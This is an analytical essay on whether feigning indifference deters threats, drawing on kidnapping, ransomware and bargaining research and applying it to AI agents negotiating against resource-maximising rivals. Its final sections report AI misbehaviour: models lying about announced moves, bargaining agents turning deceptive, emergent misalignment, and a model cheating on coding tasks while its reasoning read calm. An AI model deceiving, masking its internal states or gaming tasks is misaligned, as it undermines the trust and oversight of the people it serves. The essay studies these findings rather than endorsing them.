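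The victims' patience may not explain the results, because victims who mean to pay have more reason to keep talking, and haggling requires exchanging messages. Meurs and colleagues also did not analyse what the victims wrote, so their results cannot show whether any victims played down the value of the files or whether the criminals believed those who did.

Real alternatives had a clearer effect. Victims with fully working backups were much less likely to negotiate or pay, while those with partial backups did not differ significantly from those with none. Attackers were also less likely to offer discounts to victims with full backups, probably because many of these victims never stayed to bargain. They had an advantage because they didn't need a deal. A company that only pretends to have backups lacks this advantage, because it still can't restore its files if the attackers call its bluff.

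The criminals may also know that the victim is bluffing, since they have often read its documents. SecurityWeek's *Cyber Insurance* quotes the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, as finding evidence that attackers use stolen insurance policies to set higher demands. In Meurs and colleagues' data, insured victims got smaller discounts, which fits this account, though insured companies differ from uninsured ones in many ways.

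Giving in can reveal how much a victim cares, as it does in the extortion model. Of the 119 victims who paid, at least nine then faced a demand for more. One company paid about €10,000, but the attacker then claimed the price was per server and asked for roughly €1.3 million. The company had no backups, but it refused and spent at least €2.5 million on recovery.

### Eager sellers and blunt buyers

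Sellers in ordinary markets can also reveal how eager they are to sell. Backus, Blake and Tadelis analysed millions of bargaining exchanges on eBay in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling* (2019). Items listed at exact multiples of $100 received offers 8 to 12 per cent lower than similar items, but were 15 to 25 per cent more likely to sell. An earlier version, *Cheap Talk, Round Numbers, and the Economics of Negotiation* (2015), found that the offers also arrived 6 to 11 days sooner. Buyers seem to read a round number as a sign that the seller is eager to sell.

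An eager seller could hide his eagerness by asking $497 instead of $500, which takes no effort. Many don't, because a seller who seems less eager also attracts fewer buyers, so only those who mind less about failing to sell gain by seeming so. Suppose a round price brings an offer of $90 with a 60 per cent chance of a sale, and a precise price brings $100 with a 50 per cent chance. A seller with no use for the item expects $54 from the round price and $50 from the precise one, so the round price is better for him. If keeping the item is worth $50 to him, the round price is worth $74 on average and the precise one $75, so the precise price is better.

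*Communicating with Warmth in Distributive Negotiations Is Surprisingly Counterproductive* (Jeong, Minson and colleagues, 2019) compared warm, friendly messages from buyers with tough, firm ones that made the same first offer. The tough messages drew better counteroffers in both a field experiment and a laboratory experiment, although most people expect warmth to work better. People in the laboratory enjoyed bargaining with a tough negotiator no less than with a warm one.

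The two styles differed mainly in length and politeness. A short, blunt message may suggest that the buyer doesn't much want the item, but it may also suggest a fixed budget or a difficult customer, so the experiments are only indirect evidence that feigned indifference works. Francesca Gino, a co-author, has faced accusations of falsifying data in other papers. On Many Co-Authors, a site where her collaborators report on their joint work, the other three co-authors said that she had collected none of the data for this paper. They were arranging an independent audit in 2023.

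### Why the pretence has to hurt

Anyone can say he doesn't care, so opponents are more likely to believe him if he does something that would hurt a person who cared, such as leaving a captive in Algiers, refusing a kidnapper's next demand or letting a buyer go. If these actions didn't hurt people who cared, everyone who cared would take them and opponents would learn to ignore them, as proposers in the ultimatum game learned to ignore anger ratings.

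A family that feigns indifference by delaying payment risks the captive's life, and the more it values him, the more it stands to lose. Suppose an owner asks 150 pesos for a captive now and will take 100 at the next mission, but the captive may die in the meantime. A family that values him at 200 gains 50 by paying now and 100 by waiting, if he lives, so it should wait if his chance of survival is better than 50 per cent. A family that values him at 1,000 gains 850 by paying now and 900 by waiting, if he lives. It should wait only if his chance is better than about 94 per cent, even though it has much more to hide from the owner.

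### Withholding and destroying

Nearly all of this evidence concerns people who withhold something in order to sell it. A slave owner in Algiers had no wish to harm a captive he might sell in three years. Commercial kidnappers threaten to kill, but nobody will negotiate with a gang that kills its hostages. According to Shortland's figures in The New York Review of Books, the hostage survives in about 90 per cent of kidnappings, and in more than 97 per cent of those that professionals handle. Families who hold out are therefore usually resisting a threat that the kidnappers would rather not carry out.

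In political kidnappings, the threat to kill hostages is more real, and outcomes are much worse. Shortland writes in Good Authority that terrorists often torture or kill citizens of countries that refuse to negotiate, to put pressure on other governments that are still bargaining. Such a killing can therefore be useful to the kidnappers even when the hostage's government refuses to negotiate, whether from principle or feigned indifference. Ambrus and colleagues likewise think their findings apply better to Somali pirates than to Islamic State, which could use an execution as propaganda.

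None of these studies examines what threateners do when their targets feign indifference to a threat of destruction. The Barbary results are a poor substitute, because they depend on the captive still being there when the next mission arrives. A captor whose price the Spanish refused could ask for less later, but a threatener who has burned down an orchard can no longer demand a smaller payment to spare it.

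## Whether human-centred principals could pass as indifferent

The Spanish rescuers in Algiers had to hide their feelings from slave owners who wanted to sell. Some writers on AI worry about a more dangerous opponent, one that wants only resources and would destroy what other people love in order to get them. They imagine a future in which AI systems do almost all the work and obey their owners. In a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compared this to hiring a security guard for one's children. The guard does the work, the parents' values direct it, and the children are what the parents value. An AI guard could be as capable as any rival's AI, so the parents' own weakness would matter less, but the children would be just as easy to hurt.

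Human-centred principals are people whose AI systems obey them and who value particular people, places and ways of life. Many of the things they value are fragile goods, which are easy to destroy and hard or impossible to replace. A growth maximiser has no such attachments for a threatener to exploit, so human-centred principals might try to pass for growth maximisers.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

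People with good values would have less to fear from competition if they could do everything their rivals do. The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) examined this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. He imagined that humans control 99 per cent of the world's resources and AI systems with other goals control 1 per cent. He credits Jessica Taylor with the argument that the humans could divide into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI systems. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI systems do, all 100 shares should end up equal, leaving humans with 99 per cent of the influence over the long-term future.

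The argument requires the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that for any strategy the AI systems could use, equally rich humans have an analogous one that wins them as much "flexible influence" (influence they can decide later how to use). For example, a human's AI could copy a rival's way of making money and pay the profits into a different account. Christiano thought the assumption was close enough to true to rely on while looking for exceptions. He listed eleven, three of which matter here.

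Because humans are fragile, an AI that cares only about making paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems they live on, and humans could not threaten it in the same way. Christiano added that machines depend on complicated infrastructure, which might turn out to be a greater liability than human fragility.

Another is what he called value-sensitive bargaining. Suppose 99 per cent of agents hold one set of values and 1 per cent hold another, and the minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half. If each side values its share in proportion to its size, Ellsberg's arithmetic shows why the majority cannot copy this strategy. The minority risks 1 to gain another 49, so the threat is worth making if it has better than a 1 in 50 chance of success. A majority making the same threat to get the last 1 per cent would risk 99 to gain 1. The majority's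 critical risk when the minority threatens it is 49/99, so it should give in if it thinks destruction is more than about 50 per cent likely. Christiano had no firm view on how serious this problem is.

The third exception is recklessness. Agents who don't care whether the world survives can use profitable but dangerous strategies that cautious agents must avoid. Christiano thought this was probably a minor problem, because it is much easier to cause extinction on purpose than by accident. In the comments, Wei Dai pointed out that some people want to kill everyone, for instance to end suffering, and could build AI systems to do it. Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage.

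Carlsmith's list of exceptions includes "unique vulnerabilities", such as having to protect frail biological humans. He worries most about "locusts", agents that want to consume resources as fast as possible for its own sake. A locust might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. A paperclip maximiser would gladly agree with its rivals to avoid such waste, since it wants the galaxy for paperclips, but a locust has no reason to agree because it wants to burn things.

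### The case for acting indifferent

The argument for feigning indifference in this setting has four steps. A threatener's leverage depends on what it believes the target values. The target can change that belief by acting indifferent. The target loses less by acting indifferent than by meeting the threatener's demand. Once the threatener believes it has nothing to gain from a threat, it leaves the target alone.

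Neither Christiano nor Carlsmith proposes this. Baumann comes closest in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, where he observes that threats depend on what the threatener believes about the target's goals, and asks whether a target might "just pretend" to have different ones. He warns that the threatener may see through the pretence, and leaves the idea for another time. His essay therefore supports the first step, but support for the other three has to be inferred.

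The first step holds for harm that a threatener does only to gain leverage. But a growth maximiser may also want the land under a forest, and will then cut the forest down whether or not anyone seems to mind. Even perfectly feigned indifference therefore protects only those fragile goods that the growth maximiser has no other reason to destroy.

A principal who passes for a growth maximiser still seems to want resources, so an opponent can threaten those instead of people. That would be an improvement, because a power station is easier to replace than a village.

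### What an opponent already knows

Growth maximisers could learn what humans care about from laws, novels, hospital budgets and family photographs, without having to guess. Suppose only one of 1,000 human owners is truly indifferent to fragile goods. If just five of the others act indifferent, the six look alike, and each has only a one in six chance of being truly indifferent. In the earlier extortion example, a threatener who loses little by carrying out his threat holds back only if he thinks refusal is more than 83 per cent likely, which is well above one in six.

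Milgrom's point is that a reputation can survive while opponents are unsure what the others know. This does little to help human-centred principals pass as indifferent, because everybody knows that people love their children and homes, and knows that everybody else knows it.

The public record shows that people love their families, but not how much a particular owner would give up for a particular valley. Slave owners in Algiers knew that Spanish families loved their sons, yet they misjudged what individual captives were worth to those families. Feigned indifference to a single place or object is therefore more plausible than a claim to have no attachments at all. An opponent with enough data and patience could still reduce this uncertainty, for instance by making small demands and watching the replies.

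### Protection gives care away

An owner's actions are harder to disguise than his words. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann notes that observers learn an agent's values largely from its behaviour, so an agent that often acts to avoid death probably cares about survival. He was explaining why opponents might not believe that an agent has a goal it never acts on. By the same reasoning, they will not believe that an owner is indifferent to something he spends money protecting.

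To convince a threatener that he is indifferent to something he values, a principal would have to stop protecting it, which can cost more than paying the threatener. Suppose he owns a forest worth 100 to him that has a 10 per cent chance of burning down each year, and wardens could cut that chance to 1 per cent for 1 a year. Dismissing them would add 9 a year to his expected losses and save 1, leaving him worse off by 8 a year. Paying a threatener who demanded 10 every five years would cost him an average of only 2 a year.

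The owner could keep his wardens and hire more to guard nine forests he doesn't care about, much as the Spanish teams wrote down captives they had not come for. If each forest's wardens cost 1 a year, this adds 9 a year, again more than the threatener would take. Acting indifferent is worth the expense only for things that need little care, such as a remote mountain, or where threats are frequent and large.

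### Someone will pay

Many fragile goods matter to large numbers of people. A threatener who endangers a city or an ocean needs only one rich person, company or government to pay. If each of 100 principals has a 99 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them refuse is 37 per cent. With 1,000 principals, it is about 1 in 23,000. The true chance may be higher, because each principal may hope that somebody else will pay. Baumann notes that threateners may sometimes prefer to exploit shared attachments, since a threat to kill one person can put pressure on her entire family.

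A group could forbid its members to pay ransoms, much as the insurers at Lloyd's discipline firms that break their ransom rules. That might work, but it would show resolve rather than indifference, because a group would have no reason to ban ransoms for things its members didn't want back.

### Agents that opponents can inspect

AI agents may not be able to keep their thoughts private, as human negotiators can. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni writes that the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, expects that advanced AIs might make their promises believable by sending agents whose instructions others can audit. Baumann suggests that a threatener might run accurate simulations of the other side.

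An inspector who found an instruction to act as though the valley didn't matter would learn that it does matter and that the owner is bluffing. The owner could refuse inspection, but if owners with nothing to hide allow it, his refusal will look suspicious. He would also lose any agreement that depends on the other side being able to check his promises.

He might instead send an agent that knows nothing about his attachments. It could not reveal them, but it might trade the valley away. If he has an ignorant agent negotiate and a well-informed one protect what he values, the opponent can inspect the well-informed one. Only an agent that really is indifferent is sure to pass inspection, and it would be poor at protecting what he values.

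### Threatening the maximiser's resources

Human-centred principals could instead play the madman, threatening to ruin a growth maximiser's factories and power stations if it harms anything they love, even if doing so would hurt them terribly. Christiano's remark about machine infrastructure suggests that such a target might exist, though he does not propose the threat.

How well it would work depends on how much the maximiser has to lose. The minority in Christiano's example holds 1 per cent and hopes for 50, so its critical risk is (50 − 1) ÷ (50 − 0), or 98 per cent, and it should go ahead unless it is almost certain to lose everything. A maximiser that already holds 50 per cent and wants 60 has a critical risk of 10/60, or 17 per cent, so a moderately believable madman could deter it.

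These figures assume that the maximiser values every unit of resources equally. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends training AIs to value each extra unit less than the last, so that they would choose $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. If a maximiser valued its holdings at their square root, the critical risks would fall from 98 to 86 per cent and from 17 to 9 per cent. Such training would make counter-threats somewhat more effective, but a desperate minority would still be hard to deter.

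The threat must also be of something the maximiser dislikes. Carlsmith's locusts love building weapons, so a wasteful arms race would not trouble them. Only a threat to stop their growth might trouble them.

The two pretences also conflict. An owner who threatens revenge for his valley has to show that he cares about it, so he cannot also feign indifference to it. He may not need to act mad, since a sincere obsession with one place is the kind of extreme preference that McManus considers most useful. But opponents may doubt that he would start a war that endangers everything else he loves.

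A principal could make a threat more credible by binding an AI agent to retaliate automatically. Such commitments can go wrong, as DiGiovanni describes. Two AIs might each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of whatever they are dividing before either can see what the other has done, and then neither successor can back down.

### Refusing to respond to threats

An owner can admit that he cares and send an agent with public instructions never to pay. Inspection makes this strategy stronger, because the threatener can see that the agent will refuse. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes a threat in which Alice can spend $500 to destroy Bob's $10,000, and demands $1,000 not to do so. If she always carries out her threat after a refusal, she gains on average only if Bob is less than two-thirds likely to refuse. Once she sees that his agent always refuses, she can expect to lose $500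 by making the threat.

But a threatener who committed herself earlier, or never read the instructions, may still carry out the threat, and Bob then loses everything. Baumann adds that threateners may have a reason to punish anyone who adopts a policy that makes threats less profitable, to discourage others from doing the same. The agent must also be able to tell a threat from an ordinary offer to trade, which he considers quite difficult.

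### Surrogate goals

A different approach is to give threateners something harmless to threaten. Caspar Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann named it a surrogate goal in 2017, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. In Baumann's example, Alice comes to care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Someone who would have threatened to kill her can threaten to make the sphere instead. She may still give in, but if she refuses and he carries out the threat, she survives.

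This is almost the reverse of feigned indifference, because the agent really cares about something worthless instead of pretending not to care about something precious. Transparency therefore helps, since an opponent who inspects the agent can confirm the new goal.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to build such agents from language models. In one example, a rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the owner's business, and the surrogate threat is to burn $100. The agent should be equally likely to give in to either threat. Across 101 scenarios, simply telling the models to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked much better, as did a three-step method in which a model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into the ordinary threat,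 and responds to the translation in a fresh context. The fresh context hides the fact that the actual threat is harmless, which might otherwise lead the model to refuse.

The three-step method had fewer side effects than fine-tuning. In 1,216 other scenarios, where models could stop money from burning for reasons unrelated to bargaining, it changed their behaviour by at most 1 to 5 per cent, depending on the model, compared with about 9 per cent for fine-tuning. The experiments used older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They tested only how the target responds and did not let a threatener choose between threats, so they cannot show whether real opponents would choose the harmless threat.

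Growth maximisers seem more likely to switch to a surrogate threat than opponents who enjoy destruction, since they gain nothing from the harm. However, the surrogate threat must cost them no more to carry out than the original. If a maximiser can poison a river almost for free, it has no reason to threaten to burn $100 instead. Baumann warns that either side may have private information about these costs, so the target may have to make the surrogate threat slightly more attractive, which weakens the target's bargaining position. Surrogate goals also don't stop the payments, and a growth maximiser would use each payment to grow.

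### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves no side worse off, however they would otherwise have bargained. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) illustrates the idea with two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each can either send troops to claim it or hold back. If both send troops, they go to war and each gets −3. If only one does, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 1.

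The countries let representatives decide, but instruct them to leave the troops at home and send only a leader to make any claim. The representatives must treat a clash of claims as being as bad as war, so they should be as cautious as before. When claims clash, nobody dies and each country actually gets 1. If each representative claims the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, claims clash 1 time in 16, and the change raises each country's average result from 0.75 to 1. Both countries can see that they cannot lose by the change without estimating these odds.

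Each country's instructions take effect only if the other adopts matching ones, since otherwise a country could gain by sending troops against an unarmed rival. This again requires agents that others can inspect, or promises that they can check in some other way. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises such as disarmament, where the other side can detect a breach by watching what happens.

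Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, later found that such improvements are much more common in randomly generated games when the players can pay each other. If the players can also sell an outsider a contract that depends on the outcome, improvements exist in nearly every game where one side's gain is not exactly the other's loss.

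Even when an improvement exists, one side may reject it. An agent that knows a clash will be harmless may demand more, so its opponent may refuse to take part. DiGiovanni reports that he and his colleagues found conditions under which each agent would choose to take part (*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, 2024), but these include being able to verify how the other side would have behaved in different circumstances. A growth maximiser that regards war as waste has reason to accept a harmless substitute, but a locust that likes burning resources may prefer the war.

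### Stopping the minority

Christiano's own reply to the problem relies on prevention rather than bargaining. He wrote that "a majority can simply stop a minority from doing something bad", and need not copy the minority's methods. Human-centred principals with 99 per cent of the world's resources could prevent anyone from building a weapon that would destroy everything. They would not have to hide what they care about, and could recruit allies who care about the same things.

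Carlsmith finds this option frightening. It might mean banning the creation of agents with locust-like values, or limiting military power, reproduction and the settlement of space. The authorities enforcing such rules could become tyrannical or end growth and learning. He still concludes that the best futures would probably require much of this control. One commenter on his talk thought less might be necessary. The commenter put the chance that defence beats attack in space at about 80 per cent, and inferred that leaving locusts alone would lose perhaps 20 per cent of the future's value.

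On Earth, attack may be much easier than defence, as the threat of an engineered plague suggests. If so, the majority would have to act before the minority could carry out its threat. In Christiano's bargaining example, the 1 per cent can already destroy the world, and trying to stop them by force might provoke them to do so.

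## What a bluff of indifference would risk

Human-centred principals who cannot stop a growth maximiser by force might still try to hide what they care about. An opponent who finds the bluff plausible will probably want to check it, and even a successful bluff carries risks. Nobody has tried this against an opponent that wanted only growth, so the evidence comes from hostage-taking, bargaining experiments and research on how AI systems learn.

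### A small harm as a test

A threatener who can't tell whether an owner cares about his forest can burn one grove and watch how he reacts. The owner then has to react as an indifferent person would, which is harder than keeping quiet. An owner who wanted only resources would still demand payment for the timber, so perfect calm may look rehearsed. Posting extra guards the next morning would also reveal that he cares about the forest.

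Suppose a truly indifferent owner always passes such a test and a caring one passes 60 per cent of the time. In the earlier extortion example, the threatener held back only if he thought refusal was more than 83 per cent likely. If the threatener starts out thinking that the owner is as likely to be indifferent as not, he needs to see four calm reactions to become that sure, and a caring owner has only a 13 per cent chance of managing all four. If he starts out thinking that one owner in a thousand is indifferent, he needs to see 17. A caring owner has about a 1 in 6,000 chance of managing that many, and would lose 17 groves doing so.

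Kidnappers have used tests like this on families. In 1973, a gang in Italy seized the teenage grandson of the oil magnate J. Paul Getty, who refused to pay because he thought a ransom would endanger his other grandchildren. The kidnappers cut off the boy's ear and posted it to a newspaper, and within weeks the family paid about $3 million. The gang had first asked for about $17 million, so Getty's refusal may have lowered the ransom, but it also led the gang to maim the boy. Getty had claimed to be resolute, not indifferent, though the same test would work on either claim.

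An owner can prepare by putting replaceable things where a tester will reach them first, such as a planted wood in front of an ancient one. He can also hide his reactions. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"* quotes Schelling's remark that a firm with a debt-collecting agency is unavailable to hear its debtors' pleas. An agent that met every loss, large or small, with the same claim for compensation would also reveal little to a tester.

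### After exposure

If the owner fails the test, the threatener learns that the owner cares about the forest and can then demand more money. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* looks for alternatives to a bargaining rule that rewards threats. Under that rule, a threatener can demand $500 if his opponent would pay $1,000 to avoid the harm and he himself doesn't care about it. For each extra dollar he learns the owner would pay to protect the forest, he could therefore demand another 50 cents.

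Clear cases of someone being caught faking indifference are hard to find. The ransomware victim that paid and then faced a much larger demand is a similar case, but that company had not been pretending to be indifferent. Opponents who catch an owner faking indifference may also trust him less, as people did with negotiators who faked anger. They may then test every other claim of indifference he makes.

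He can limit the damage by using separate agents and records for each thing he is hiding, so that one exposure does not lead to another. A binding rule against paying, adopted beforehand, would also stop him from meeting the higher demand, though the threatener might still burn the forest.

### When the bluff succeeds

If a threatener believes that nobody cares about a forest, it has no reason to either threaten or spare it. Suppose a growth maximiser is building a road, and going around the forest would cost it 3 more than going through. An owner who values the forest at 100 would pay 4 for the detour, and both would gain. But an owner who has spent years feigning indifference can't make that offer without revealing that he values the forest. The growth maximiser therefore builds through it, saving 3, and the owner loses 100.

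A medieval story illustrates the danger. In 1152, King Stephen of England besieged Newbury Castle while holding William, the young son of its lord, John Marshal, as a hostage. John refused to surrender, and Stephen threatened to catapult the boy over the walls. John replied that he had "the anvils and the hammer to forge still better sons". Stephen relented. If John's words convinced the king, they made the boy useless as a hostage, and William survived only because the king showed mercy, which an opponent that wants only growth would not do.

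Understating an attachment is therefore safer than denying it. If the owner claims to value the forest at 10, for its timber and clean water, he can still pay 4 for the detour. Under the bargaining rule above, a threatener who believes him will demand only 5. A general law, such as a ban on clearing any old woodland, would also protect the forest without revealing who loves it.

### Paying, refusing or bluffing

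Suppose the owner values his forest at 100, but the threatener guesses that he values it at 40 and demands half of that, or 20. If the owner pays, he loses 20 and keeps the forest. If he openly refuses, there is a 25 per cent chance that the threatener burns it, so he loses 25 on average.

If the owner bluffs, the threatener first burns a grove worth 5 to him. A threatener who believes the bluff makes no demand, but has a 5 per cent chance of later clearing the forest for some other purpose, which adds an average loss of 5 for the owner. A threatener who detects the bluff learns the forest's true value to the owner and demands 50, which the owner pays. If d is the chance of detection, the owner's average loss from bluffing is 5 + 5(1 − d) + 50d, or 10 + 45d.

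| Chance of detection | Loss from paying | Loss from open refusal | Loss from bluffing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 25 | 10 |
| 10% | 20 | 25 | 14.5 |
| 25% | 20 | 25 | 21.25 |
| 50% | 20 | 25 | 32.5 |
| 100% | 20 | 25 | 55 |

Bluffing is worse than paying when the chance of detection exceeds 22 per cent, and worse than open refusal when it exceeds 33 per cent. A caring owner who fails 40 per cent of tests would therefore do better to pay or refuse openly than to bluff.

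The comparison changes if paying once invites more demands. Three payments of 20 would cost 60, which is more than a bluff that was certain to fail would cost. However, an exposed bluffer might also have to pay repeatedly.

The forest's value to its owner matters even more. Suppose the owner values it at 1,000 and the threatener still guesses 40. The 5 per cent chance that the threatener clears it for convenience then costs the owner 50 on average, so a bluff costs at least 55 even if nobody detects it. The owner should pay the 20. A bluff of indifference is therefore a poor way to protect what an owner values most, though it suits less valuable things that he would still be sorry to lose.

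### Two bluffs at once

The threatener may be bluffing too. He says he will burn the forest however much it hurts him, the owner says he doesn't mind, and each expects the other to give in. If each bluffs half the time, independently of the other, both will bluff a quarter of the time. The threatener may then burn the forest because he has committed himself to doing so or wants to protect his reputation, even though he would rather not burn it and the owner would have paid to save it.

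*Safe Pareto Improvements* (2024) describes this kind of miscoordination, in which each side's strategy would make sense if the other had chosen a matching one, as in the game of Chicken. More intelligence may not prevent it. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* warns that early AI systems with general, human-like abilities could still bargain badly, and that their incompatible demands could lead to war.

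The drawn-out disputes among people who copied stubborn computer players offer some support for this worry, and so does an experiment with language models. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), models playing a game about sustainability announced what they would do next. They did not follow through on 44 per cent of these announcements without permission to lie, and 65 per cent with it. Most of the false announcements threatened an attack that never came or named the wrong target. A player who noticed this would have good reason to ignore threats, including sincere ones.

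Training could make the problem worse. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that training bargaining agents to pursue their own gain made them less honest, although nothing in the training rewarded deception. When the two sides trained together, they settled into a one-sided pattern that left them worse off overall.

A delay between refusal and punishment would give both sides time to back down, provided that neither had made a binding commitment. A decoy could make it harmless to carry out the threat, like the burnt money in the surrogate-goal experiments. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a threatener has no reason to prefer the decoy if the target's agent cares equally about both. They suggest making the agent slightly less willing to give in to threats against the real thing. But opponents must be able to trust that the agent cares about the decoy as much as the real thing, so an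 owner can't use a decoy to protect a forest that he claims not to care about.

### Allies and the people under protection

An owner who tells a threatener that he doesn't care about a valley also tells his allies and the people who live there. An ally who would have helped defend it may decide not to, or may trade it away in a deal of his own. The residents may look for another protector, perhaps the threatener.

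The kidnapping of Aldo Moro shows how a hard line can sound to the person at risk. On 16 March 1978, the Red Brigades, an Italian far-left group, seized the former prime minister and killed his five bodyguards. They wanted a prisoner exchange, but the government took a hard line against negotiating. Moro wrote 86 letters from captivity to his party's leaders, his family and the Pope, and raised the possibility of negotiating for his release. In one, he wondered whether American or German instructions were behind the hard line. His colleagues had not claimed to be indifferent to him, but he had begun to doubt their motives. His captors killed him after 54 days.

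The owner could tell his friends the truth in private, but any of them might leak it. If each has a 2 per cent chance of doing so, telling 13 people creates a 23 per cent chance that the secret gets out. That risk alone makes bluffing worse than paying in the example above. It is safer to tell very few people and to bluff only about places and objects, which cannot feel abandoned.

### Agents that learn not to care

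An owner who bluffs through AI agents has to make them act indifferent, with instructions or further training. Training a model on a narrow task can also change how it behaves in unrelated situations. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure computer code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) reports it under many conditions, including reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards.

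None of this research involved training a model to feign indifference, so applying it here is an inference. An agent that has learned to act indifferent to threats against its owner's valley might also act indifferent to a user's illness or to harm to other people's valleys.

Other results suggest that the effect could stay narrow. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared a model's internal activity on the training examples with its activity on each test question. The less similar the two were, the less evil the model's answer was after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data. Changing the format of the examples but not their content, for instance from advice to code, cut misaligned answers by about half on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found the effect brittle and sensitive to superficial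 features such as the length of the training answers.

In the experiment closest to this case, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models to sound warmer, and the models' error rates rose by about 7 percentage points on average (*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*). They also trained two of the models to sound cold and emotionally neutral, which changed error rates by anything from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. So a cold manner doesn't necessarily make a model less accurate, but the tests didn't measure concern for people, and the cold models weren't hiding anything.

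Training a model to behave well in one setting also doesn't always improve its behaviour in others. Anthropic found in 2026 that training a model on ethical dilemmas like those in a test improved its results on that test but not in separate audits. An owner therefore can't assume that a little training in kindness will undo the effects of feigning indifference.

Even if an agent trained to bluff passed ordinary tests, its feigned indifference might still appear outside the negotiations it was meant for. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were for fish dishes containing poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions, but when a user mentioned feeling bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned. By analogy, an agent trained to seem uncaring in ransom talks might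 be kind in everyday conversation but callous when a hospital asks it to negotiate the price of a drug.

An owner might hope to avoid this by telling the agent during training that the indifference is an act. Researchers use a similar technique, called inoculation prompting, in which a training instruction asks for the bad behaviour or presents it as acceptable. Dubiński and colleagues found that the technique removed misalignment on standard tests, but that some of the misalignment returned under harmless instructions similar in form to the training instruction, and under instructions with the opposite meaning. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the behaviour returned more strongly when the new instruction produced internal activity closer to what the training instruction had produced.

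The agent might also learn to hide things from its owner. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) warns that training a model to suppress emotional expression could teach it to mask its internal states, and that this deception could spread. Anthropic did not test that prediction, but it found that artificially strengthening a pattern linked to desperation made Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheat more on coding tasks, sometimes while its reasoning read as calm and methodical.

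A human owner who spends years neglecting a valley and calling it worthless may also come to care less about it, much as the deep actors in the anger experiments made themselves feel the anger they showed. This is conjecture, but an owner who stopped caring about the valley would no longer have a reason to protect it.

Researchers still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread to other behavior, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that existing remedies reduce the problem without removing it. Instructing a model to feign indifference may be safer than training it to. Ibrahim and colleagues found that telling models to be warm had weaker and less consistent side effects than training them to be warm. If training is unavoidable, also training the model on documents that explain why it should feign indifference might limit the spread. In *Model Spec Midtraining*,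 Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that identical fine-tuning can produce different values depending on which documents about its intended behavior a model was trained on beforehand. The owner should also use the bluffing agent only for bluffing, and test it in conversations that resemble the negotiations it trained on.
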